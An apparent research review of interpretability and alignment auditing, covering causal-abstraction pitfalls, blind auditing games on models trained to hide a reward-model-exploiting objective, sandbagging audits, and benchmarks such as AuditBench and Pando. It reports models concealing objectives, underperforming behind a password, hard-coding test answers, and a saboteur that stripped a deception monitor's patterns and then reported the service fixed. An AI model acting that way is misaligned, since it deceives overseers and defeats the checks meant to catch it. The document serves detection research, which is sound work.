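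The result depends on being able to combine a direction that varies with the input and another that affects the output. Requiring the effect to survive removal of the disconnected part and comparing it with a swap of the whole activation both limit this. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that swapping the whole residual stream reduced the preference by 123.6 percent, and that even the validated residual-stream direction had a larger effect. A learned direction can therefore exaggerate a real effect as well as create a new one. Checking that the edit is no larger than natural differences between activations would not reveal this, because a swap along one direction is never larger than the full difference.

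### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS assumes that variables occupy linear subspaces, but the theory of causal abstraction does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if DAS's rotation is replaced by any reversible map, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it.

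The result depends mainly on two of the assumptions. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations, so a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input from an activation, compute whatever variable the algorithm calls for and store it in its own coordinate. The second is that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output. After a swap, the reverse map can therefore return an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, but the map has done the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

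The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the researchers also tested untrained networks. The algorithm they used for the "John and Mary" task has one variable, which records which name the sentence repeats. Using a flexible nonlinear map, they aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million weights. On the task with pairs of objects, a linear map could find the variables in early layers but not in the third, which had seemed to show where the network stores them. With a nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared.

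Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test meaningful again, since a linear map can do much less of the computation itself. In the largest Pythia model, linear IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, whereas a powerful nonlinear map scored nearly 100 percent from the start. Sutter and colleagues cannot formally justify preferring the linear result, but the empirical case for it is reasonable so far. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although researchers had found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks.

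Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran ordinary distributed alignment search on untrained networks. They found no improvement over chance in small networks, but interchange intervention accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A larger space gives the search more random structure to fit.

Testing on new kinds of input also helps. When Sutter and colleagues tested the nonlinear map on names they had not used to fit it, IIA was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from limited data will generalise.

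Suppose an auditor claims that a model first computes whether it is being tested and that its behavior then depends on the result. A flexible map fitted to a few hundred prompts might find a variable matching this description in almost any model. The claim is much better supported if a linear subspace is enough to capture the variable, if swapping its value between prompts still changes behavior as predicted on kinds of prompt not used for fitting, and if the same procedure fails on a copy of the model with random weights.

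### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation may pass the test, even when the set of candidates is limited. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that compute logical functions, for which they could list every candidate explanation. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and different interpretations of the same circuit. When they started from algorithms instead, they found several algorithms that fitted the same network, and several subspaces of the network that fitted the same algorithm.

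Different algorithms can be competing explanations of the same network. A network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is true might compute "at least one" and "not both", or it might check the two possible cases separately. These explanations disagree about the intermediate steps, but IIA compares only final outputs. Wu and colleagues give a simpler example, the function $x - x + x$. The output could come from the first $x$, with the other two terms cancelling, or from the last $x$, with the first two cancelling.

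Matching behaviour and perfect interchange intervention accuracy are not enough to single out one explanation. Stricter tests, such as swapping several variables at once or fixing each variable's location before the search, could rule out some candidates. Someone who only wants to switch off a behaviour doesn't need a unique explanation, because any explanation that predicts how to do so will work. Uniqueness matters more for a claim about a hidden objective, because two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may predict different behaviour on other prompts.

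### A benchmark for circuits and variables

*MIB* (2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on two tracks. In the circuit localisation track, a method ranks a model's components or submits circuits of several sizes. The benchmark measures how faithful the circuit is at each size and takes the area under the resulting curve. A method that recovers most of the behaviour with 1 percent of the components therefore scores higher than one that needs 20 percent. The score rewards faithful and compact circuits but does not test whether they are complete.

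In causal variable localisation, each method provides a location and a featurizer, which converts the activation there into features. The benchmark changes the features that are supposed to hold a given variable and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, much as IIA does.

The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods such as attribution patching, which estimate each component's effect, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep. For finding variables, supervised methods such as DAS provided the best features. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation.

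DAS had an advantage because it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. As with probes, the result favours the supervised method only when an auditor already has a hypothesis.

Later entries improved on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for locating circuits, and nonlinear featurizers substantially improved scores for locating variables. These featurizers may have found variables that linear methods miss, but Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that a more powerful featurizer could also raise the score by doing more of the computation itself. Running the same featurizers on untrained copies of the models would help distinguish these explanations.

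## Blind audits of models trained to hide an objective

When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing wrong, nobody can tell whether the model has no undesired objective or the auditors missed it. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, and ask auditors who know nothing about the flaw to look for it. The builders can score the audit because they know what the flaw is. In an auditing game, a red team builds the model and a blue team investigates it.

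### Training a model to please its graders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an auditing game whose target model other researchers have since audited several times. The paper defines a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing that objective in many settings, including ones absent from its training.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which imitate human judgement imperfectly. A model with information about these models' errors might learn to exploit them, even when it could predict that users would not want this.

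Training can produce a behaviour without producing the intended objective. A model that adds chocolate to recipes might do so to please a reward model or just out of habit. To tell these apart, Marks and colleagues taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about reward models, then rewarded it for acting on only part of what it had learned.

Another Claude model wrote 522,670 documents, including company memos and paper abstracts, about an invented Oxford study. The study had supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate even where it doesn't belong, and penalising advice to see a doctor. After training on the documents, Haiku assigned an average probability of 90 percent to the correct answers on multiple-choice questions about them, up from 42 percent. At this stage it exploited the biases only slightly more often than the original model.

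The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning. They held out the other five and removed every example answer where one could have applied. Among answers where a trained bias could apply, the share that exploited it rose from 23 percent in the original Haiku to 37 percent. For the held-out biases, the share rose from 17 to 45 percent, although training had never rewarded them.

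Another test put several news articles in the prompt, one of which reported a new reward-model bias, such as a preference for code blocks, and asked the model a question about a different article. The model exploited the bias more often when the article attributed it to reward models than to another group, such as mathematicians. Neither the original Haiku nor the model trained only on the documents showed much difference between the two cases. Models given the later training without the documents exploited reward-model biases much less often, so the behaviour depended on what the model had learned about reward models.

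These results support the claim that the final model had an objective in the behavioural sense, but only loosely, since it still ignored the held-out biases more than half the time. The model was also trained to conceal this objective. On prompts designed to expose reward-model biases, it discussed them in 39 percent of its replies before concealment training and 3 percent afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace this same model's answer "Chocolate".

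### Four teams and one target

Four teams investigated the model for up to three days. They first looked for anything concerning. The red team then told them that the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and asked them to find the cause and other behaviours that shared it. Ending poems this way was one of the held-out biases, so the fine-tuning data contained no examples of it. A report was correct if it traced the behaviour to reward-model biases that the model had learned about and listed more than 90 percent of those biases.

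| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

Three teams succeeded, all by finding the invented documents in the pretraining data they received. These documents made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million sequences. On Team 1, one researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and read through the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features active on the final full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that fired on text about reward-model biases.

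Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd behaviours. One SAE feature fired when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. Similar features led the team to a few training examples in which the red team had accidentally left traces of the model's planning. The team later wrote a prompt listing the strange behaviours it had found, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt concerned reward-model biases.

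Team 3 used a prefill attack, which means they wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. Some of the hundreds of samples mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which the team could search for in the training data. They found the invented documents slightly sooner by coincidence, because they had just searched for "Carlos Mendoza", one of the made-up names that kept recurring in the output of the model that wrote those documents.

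Team 4 found fewer than 15 percent of the behaviours and never identified their cause. It came close at times, such as when the model gave itself an average of 8.5 after being asked to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10. But without the training data, the team could not rule out that somebody had trained each quirk directly. The task was possible in principle, because the model would describe the Oxford study in detail to anyone who knew to ask about it.

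The teams also followed false leads. Two investigated why the model treated 2025 as the current year, which was a side effect of the invented documents. Some searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model kept adding to its answers. The model added them because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to answers that include them.

Team 4 lacked both weights and training data, and its members came from outside Anthropic, so the game cannot cleanly separate the effects of these disadvantages. The missing data probably mattered most, because Team 3 used its access to the weights only to sample text. In a trial before the game, a researcher with the same full access as Teams 1 and 2 investigated a prototype for nine hours and still failed.

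### Eight techniques after the game

Marks and colleagues then studied eight techniques without blinding, including two that search the training data. Keyword searches for most biases failed, although searches for "AI model" and "concerning behavior" worked. Semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, did better. When the query was Team 1's sentence, an invented document ranked 20th. Descriptions of a bias often worked as queries too, but examples of the model acting on one usually did not.

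Two other techniques use only the model's outputs. The first is the prefill attack. Concealment training had covered such attacks, but 11 percent of replies to one of them still mentioned reward models or training from human feedback. The second technique has the model write as someone other than the assistant, since it had been trained to conceal the objective only in the assistant role. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, the simulated user revealed the biases in 1.2 percent of transcripts. When it continued ordinary prose about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4 percent of the texts revealed important information. These rates may be unrealistically high, because the model's training data stated the secret explicitly. Even with an empty prompt, the model wrote about the biases 2.4 percent of the time.

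The remaining four techniques use the model's internals:

- Adding random noise to activations made the model reveal information slightly more often, but always in fewer than 1 percent of replies.
- Steering with each SAE feature in turn showed which ones changed the probability of an odd answer, such as chocolate in lasagne. The reward-model features ranked high, but often with the wrong sign, so that strengthening them made the behaviour less likely. The method also worked best with settings that a blind auditor would have had no obvious reason to choose.
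- Reading the most active features on a prompt, as Team 1 had done, worked well.
- Reading the features active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn also worked. Of a million features, 83 were active on that marker for more than 90 percent of ordinary questions, and two of the 83 concerned reward-model biases.

The semantic search result weakens the case that Team 1 won the game because of SAEs. The search used a small, separate language model and no information from the target model, so it could not have uncovered anything hidden in the target. The SAE feature may also have simply matched text about AI behaving badly with other text about AI.

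But SAEs also worked where semantic search failed. When the model gave an ordinary answer about wedding rings and added the atomic number of gold, the reward-model feature ranked 18th by total activity. Nothing in that answer resembles a document about reward models, so the feature connected the behaviour to knowledge in the model. The feature was also active on the opening marker, which has no topic. This is good evidence that SAEs can reveal something a search of the data cannot. However, the researchers thought to examine the marker only after noticing the feature there, and they had trained the SAE on text that included the invented documents.

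### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Software agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often they succeed and how that rate changes with the available tools. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an investigator agent, a language model that carries out an audit on its own. The agent solved the reward-model game in 13 percent of runs. Because it tended to fixate on early hypotheses, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42 percent.

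If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success with probability

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 75\%,$$

but someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so Anthropic warns that the rates may not carry over to other targets.

Anthropic published the full transcript of one run of nearly 800 turns. By turn 30 the agent had noticed that the model promoted products and blamed a commercial bias. At turn 126 it found the invented study in the training data, and soon gave nearly the right explanation. But it kept investigating and convinced itself that the model had learned coordinated falsehoods about almost every area of knowledge. Its evidence included odd chemistry in answers about beekeeping, a subject it thought no study of reward models would cover. A general tendency to add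 facts about chemical elements could explain much of this evidence.

The final report listed 139 behaviours, including "Multiple examples when one would suffice", although the red team had planted only 52 biases. The original grading rule checks whether a report contains the true biases, regardless of how many false ones it also lists. With a model whose biases were not already known, a developer would have to investigate all 139.

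### The same objective in an open model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the target from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it with its training data. They used the same invented documents but replaced reinforcement learning with training on pairs of better and worse answers. The model learned to exploit the held-out biases, while a version trained only on examples of good answers did not generalise as well.

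Concealment worked better than it had in Haiku. Automated questioning that had led earlier versions to reveal the objective almost never worked on the final one, even when the questioner already knew the objective. Having the model write as a user or continue prose about the assistant also stopped working. Those techniques may therefore have worked on Haiku only because its concealment training was weak, since Marks and colleagues had cut that training short for technical reasons.

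Even an SAE trained on the original Llama, without the invented documents, had a feature that fired where the model exploited biases, whether it was quoting a country's population, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. The feature was among the 20 most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it also fired on the invented documents. In the original Llama, however, it fired mainly on chemistry and other technical text, with some activity on text about machine learning. An auditor who labelled it from that text might have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind game and do not know whether the feature would have helped anyone win one.

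### Finding the cause without the training data

Outside auditors rarely have a model's training data, and a real objective may not be stated in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore audited the Haiku target again in 2026 using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that did not mention the Oxford study, and gave them to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the original game.

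Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, and found one that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE did not reliably help in any setting. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward-model bias. Similarly, the 2025 agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the target's own training data but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents.

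Agents with only the pretraining data outperformed agents that also had the later fine-tuning data. Agents with both expected the flaw to come from fine-tuning and spent most of their time searching that data. Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the relevant documents almost at once, so an NLA added nothing. NLAs mainly helped agents connect a quirk to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

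Two features of the experiment make the NLA result less general than it sounds:

- **The layer.** The researchers trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA two thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but never mentioned reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
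- **The grading.** Success now meant identifying the cause, without listing 90 percent of the biases. The researchers also changed the automated grader to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier grader had undervalued it. They checked the new grader against 22 reports that they had marked by hand and then froze it. The change is reasonable, but it means that the results cannot be compared with the 13 and 42 percent of 2025.

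The NLA's weights were copied from the target, so they also already contained the secret. The NLA might have recognised chocolate in a recipe and supplied the rest from memory. If so, it would work much like having the model write as someone other than the assistant, since both methods draw out the same knowledge in a role that concealment training had not covered. The description would still help an auditor, but it would not show that the model represented this idea while it answered. An NLA started from the original Haiku, which never learned about the study, would help to test this.

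### Deliberate underperformance and honest weakness

The game played by Marks and colleagues had no benign model, so it could not measure how often auditors wrongly flag one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included three in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during a test, for example so that a dangerous model appears safe to release. The red team made five models for the blue team to audit, and each team had three or four members. The red team trained two of the models to perform like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, which allowed the referee to confirm that they could do better. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious.

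To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90 percent to each sandbagger and at most 50 percent to each benign model, and give clear evidence for each accusation. It had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then another 80 with training allowed.

| Model | What it was | Probability before training access | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
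| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one of the five models at first and two at the end. Coin tosses would get two and a half right on average. The rules encouraged extreme answers, so the team was probably less confident than its probabilities suggest. Even so, its first report recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release.

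Reading transcripts did not work on Cedar because it made the mistakes a weaker model would make. Honest failures, in turn, looked deliberate. Yew was the small reference model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 percent on a science test as a possible attempt to land near 50 and look neither weak nor strong.

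Changing the prompt also gave the team misleading results. They expected encouraging prompts to improve a sandbagging model's performance more than an honest model's, but some benign models improved more than Cedar did, even with unrelated prompts.

Linear probes for deception were probably the best method available before the blue team had training access. The team trained them on activations from a model told to play an honest or a dishonest character, and the probes gave clearly raised scores on Cedar across many tasks. But they also gave raised scores on double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and they did not work on Oak. The blue team could not tell which scores to trust, so it largely ignored the Cedar scores, which were right. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the Cedar scores fell when they supplied the password. This supports the probe result, but the blue team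 did not have the password during the game.

Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. For Oak, the researchers discovered this only afterwards, because the blue team had run out of time. However, one correct answer also raised Baobab's science score by 10 percentage points. Training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, since a developer can measure the improved model without knowing why it improved. Sandbagging may also be harder to remove when a model follows a real goal rather than a simple trained rule.

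After the game, the researchers used SAEs to find some suspicious features, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging. They could not say whether a blinded team would have avoided false accusations. The blue team had done better in an easier trial game, where the sandbaggers made more obvious mistakes and the benign models had no odd habits. It caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no benign model.

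### Three saboteurs that did not hide

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a much easier case in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files or giving bad advice, but did not train them to hide the sabotage from auditors. Two other versions were benign. An automated agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who normally helps audit new Claude models then had two hours to judge all five.

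The researcher correctly classified all five models, with more than 97 percent confidence that each saboteur was guilty and less than 50 percent that each benign model was. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur removed the patterns the program searched for and reported that the service was fixed. The benign models also raised some suspicion. One gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor, but the researcher found no other clear examples.

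On its own, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and usually scored those conversations correctly, but lost the evidence when it summarised them. Suppose 10 of 2,100 conversations score 9 for sabotage instead of 2. The average rises by only

$$\frac{10 \times (9 - 2)}{2100} \approx 0.03.$$

All five models also misbehaved erratically more often than released Claude models did, and this erratic behavior hid such a small difference. The human succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

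When sabotage is rare but blatant, an auditor can therefore learn more from the worst conversations than from averages. This would not work against a model whose every act of sabotage looks like an honest mistake. Such a model might be detectable only by its average performance, which again makes it hard to tell sandbagging from weakness. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents investigate this effectively.

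### From planted flaws to unplanted ones

A game measures how well particular auditors, with particular tools and a particular amount of time, find a particular flaw. A failure is informative, because it shows that a clean report from the same auditors would not have ruled that flaw out. Success on a planted flaw tells a developer less about other flaws. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find it 42 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still

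$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.58}{0.1 \times 0.58 + 0.9} \approx 6\%.$$

This calculation assumes that auditors would find an unplanted objective as often as a planted one, which no auditing game can establish. The reward-model target is probably easier than a natural case in one way, because half a million documents described its hidden objective. These gave auditors something to search for, and may have made the objective easier for the model to describe and for an SAE to represent. An objective that emerged gradually from ordinary training might leave no such documents. The target may be harder in another way, because the model was trained to conceal its objective, and a model with an accidental flaw might not be.

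The evidence on behaviour that nobody planted is less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, NLAs did not help to predict the effects of prompt edits related to unexpected behaviours that an automated search had found in language models. This task differs from uncovering a secret, and those models may have had nothing to hide. Still, it is unclear whether the NLA's success on the reward-model target would carry over to behaviour whose cause the model never learned to describe.

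## Benchmarks that compare auditing tools across many models

An auditing game with a single target cannot show whether a tool works well in general or only on that target. In 2026, researchers built collections of dozens or hundreds of models with known flaws and ran the same automated auditor on all of them, changing only its tools. Other groups then found that the results depend heavily on how the models were trained.

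### Fifty-six models, fourteen behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

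The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. For the others, they used 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Each target model also received one of two kinds of concealment training. An automated questioner drew admissions out of a model playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. The milder version trained the targets to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger version also penalised the original admissions, using a method called KTO. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gives 56 models.

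Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026. They reported that before concealment training, models trained on documents disclosed their behaviour on about 51 percent of test prompts, and models trained on conversations did so on about 9 percent. After concealment training with KTO, the rates fell to about 2 and 1 percent. The researchers later found that 11 percent of the KTO training pairs had taught the models to write the user's next message, so they retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

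The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and it usually had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
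| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the auditor has begun, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use techniques from the 2025 auditing game. In a scaffolded tool, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results. Without scaffolding, the same techniques succeeded in 34.5 to 35.0 percent of runs, no better than chat. The gain therefore came from the number and variety of the prompts.

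Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the logit lens helped little on any type of target. Activation oracles, which describe activations in words, were among the better white-box tools. On document-trained models with the milder concealment, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9 percent success rate, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6 percent on the same models. On models with KTO training, the white-box tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

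This comparison somewhat favours the scaffolded tools because they generated new prompts in response to hints from the agent, whereas the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools returned readings from a fixed set of 50 prompts. Nobody knows how well the fixed-prompt tools would have done if they had also used new prompts based on the agent's hints.

How a model was trained mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3 percent of runs on document-trained models with milder concealment and 22.2 percent on conversation-trained models with KTO. On the harder models, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

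A low success rate is hard to interpret if the target rarely shows its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama. They also released versions made from Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) checked 13 of those and found that only 7 clearly showed the planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. The flattery model failed, for example, which could be because it seldom flattered or because ordinary Qwen flattered almost as much.

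### From a tool's output to a correct guess

One AuditBench model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific laws. In the document-trained version with milder concealment, the agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool collected the 50 strongest features at each token of its generic prompts, then discarded features about syntax and dropped tokens whose features had no common theme. The remaining features included some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model revealed its bias.

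If SAEs made no difference, nine successes would split this unevenly in their favour less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers picked this example from 672 combinations of a model and an added tool, so some large gaps would arise by chance. But the agent's questions followed naturally from the features, which makes luck a less likely explanation here. The agent also succeeded without the SAE, in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion.

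More often, a tool produced relevant evidence and the agent still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they also gave each tool's output directly to a language model judge, without an investigation. In one version of this test, they told the judge the hidden behaviour and asked only whether the output pointed to it, which is much easier than guessing the behaviour.

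They found three reasons for the gap. Agents often made poor use of a tool or ignored it. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents that could write the opening of the target's reply often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

Noisy tools also distracted agents from questions that would have worked. With Petri's reports, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as without them. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which is not among the 14 behaviours. Success on the models that care strongly about animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Petri helped with the models that defer to mistaken users, raising success from 17 runs to 41. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models admitted to misconduct they had not been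 trained for.

The agents did not always form the right hypothesis, even from good evidence. One target model hard-codes the answers to visible tests when a programming problem is impossible, then presents the result as a complete solution. The SAE had a feature for input and output formats in programming contests, which is a strong hint to anyone who already knows the behaviour. The agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might do better, so AuditBench's figures for SAEs partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5.

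### When models do not explain themselves

The regulation example also shows why it is hard to attribute a success to information from a model's internals. SAEs look valuable compared with one success in 16, but not compared with the 15 that better prompting achieved. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. If prompting alone can uncover a behaviour, a white-box tool may seem to add information about the model when it has only made up for weak prompting.

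To control for this, they trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled fields. Some models decide whether to buy a car, some choose films, and some decide whether to violate a safety policy. Each follows its own randomly generated decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields. For example, a model might violate the policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

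A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, naming only fields that the decision did not use. The rest learned to answer without giving a reason. The auditor, GPT-5.1, then received a model's answers to ten inputs, usually with one tool's output for the same inputs, and inferred a rule. GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the model's answers to the other 90 inputs.

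Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's stated reasons, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Write $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which also sees $X$. Zhong and colleagues prove that

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

$I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has all the other information. If the stated reasons reveal the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help an ideal predictor. If the tool supplies 0.005 nats (a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats), the best possible accuracy can rise by at most $\sqrt{0.0025} = 0.05$, or 5 percentage points.

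The bound does not apply directly to the language models in the experiment, because they are not ideal predictors. A tool could help them by drawing attention to a pattern already visible in the examples. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared every tool with an auditor that saw the same ten examples. The table shows the percentage of answers each auditor predicted correctly.

| Added to the ten examples | No reason | True reason | False reason |
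|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models gave true reasons, asking for them worked best. When they gave false reasons or none, gradients and RelP, a modified gradient method, improved predictions by about 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably improve them. Each average is uncertain by about 2 points.

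RelP's advantage was larger for identifying which fields the model used than for predicting its answers. On a score that penalizes both missed and wrongly named fields, auditors with RelP scored 78.4 for models that gave no reason, while auditors with only the examples scored 61.6. Much of this advantage disappeared in the predictions because ten examples are too few to recover a complicated rule's exact thresholds. With four fields, every auditor predicted 57 to 61 percent of answers correctly.

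Zhong and colleagues think gradients helped because they show what the model does with a field, whereas the other tools mostly show which fields are in the prompt. To test this, they had each tool score the importance of five fields in the car models. The field's identity explained 3 percent of the variance in RelP's scores, and whether the rule used that field explained another 56 percent. For the logit lens, the figures were 47 and 2 percent. The logit lens might score "color" highly because the word is in the prompt, even if color doesn't affect the model's decision.

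Better use of the examples can also match some of the gain from gradients. For models that gave false reasons, a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without access to the model's internals, scored 78.5 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for RelP. The program had an advantage because it searched only for trees, which was the form the rules took. But the auditors with RelP also had an advantage, because they knew which ten fields might matter, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have such a list.

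### Traces of narrow training

Both benchmarks assume that a planted flaw resembles one that arises without anyone intending it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a reason to doubt this. They ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens:

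$$\bar\delta_j = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{texts}}\big(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\big).$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ in the middle layer. The researchers translated $\bar\delta_j$ into tokens and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "Culinary". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began describing how to bake a cake.

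The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. An agent with these readings and five chances to question each model identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the readings did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can reduce its training error by always representing cakes. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with its value from the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning on varied chat data left few or no such traces, so a tool that detects them might find planted flaws and miss natural ones.

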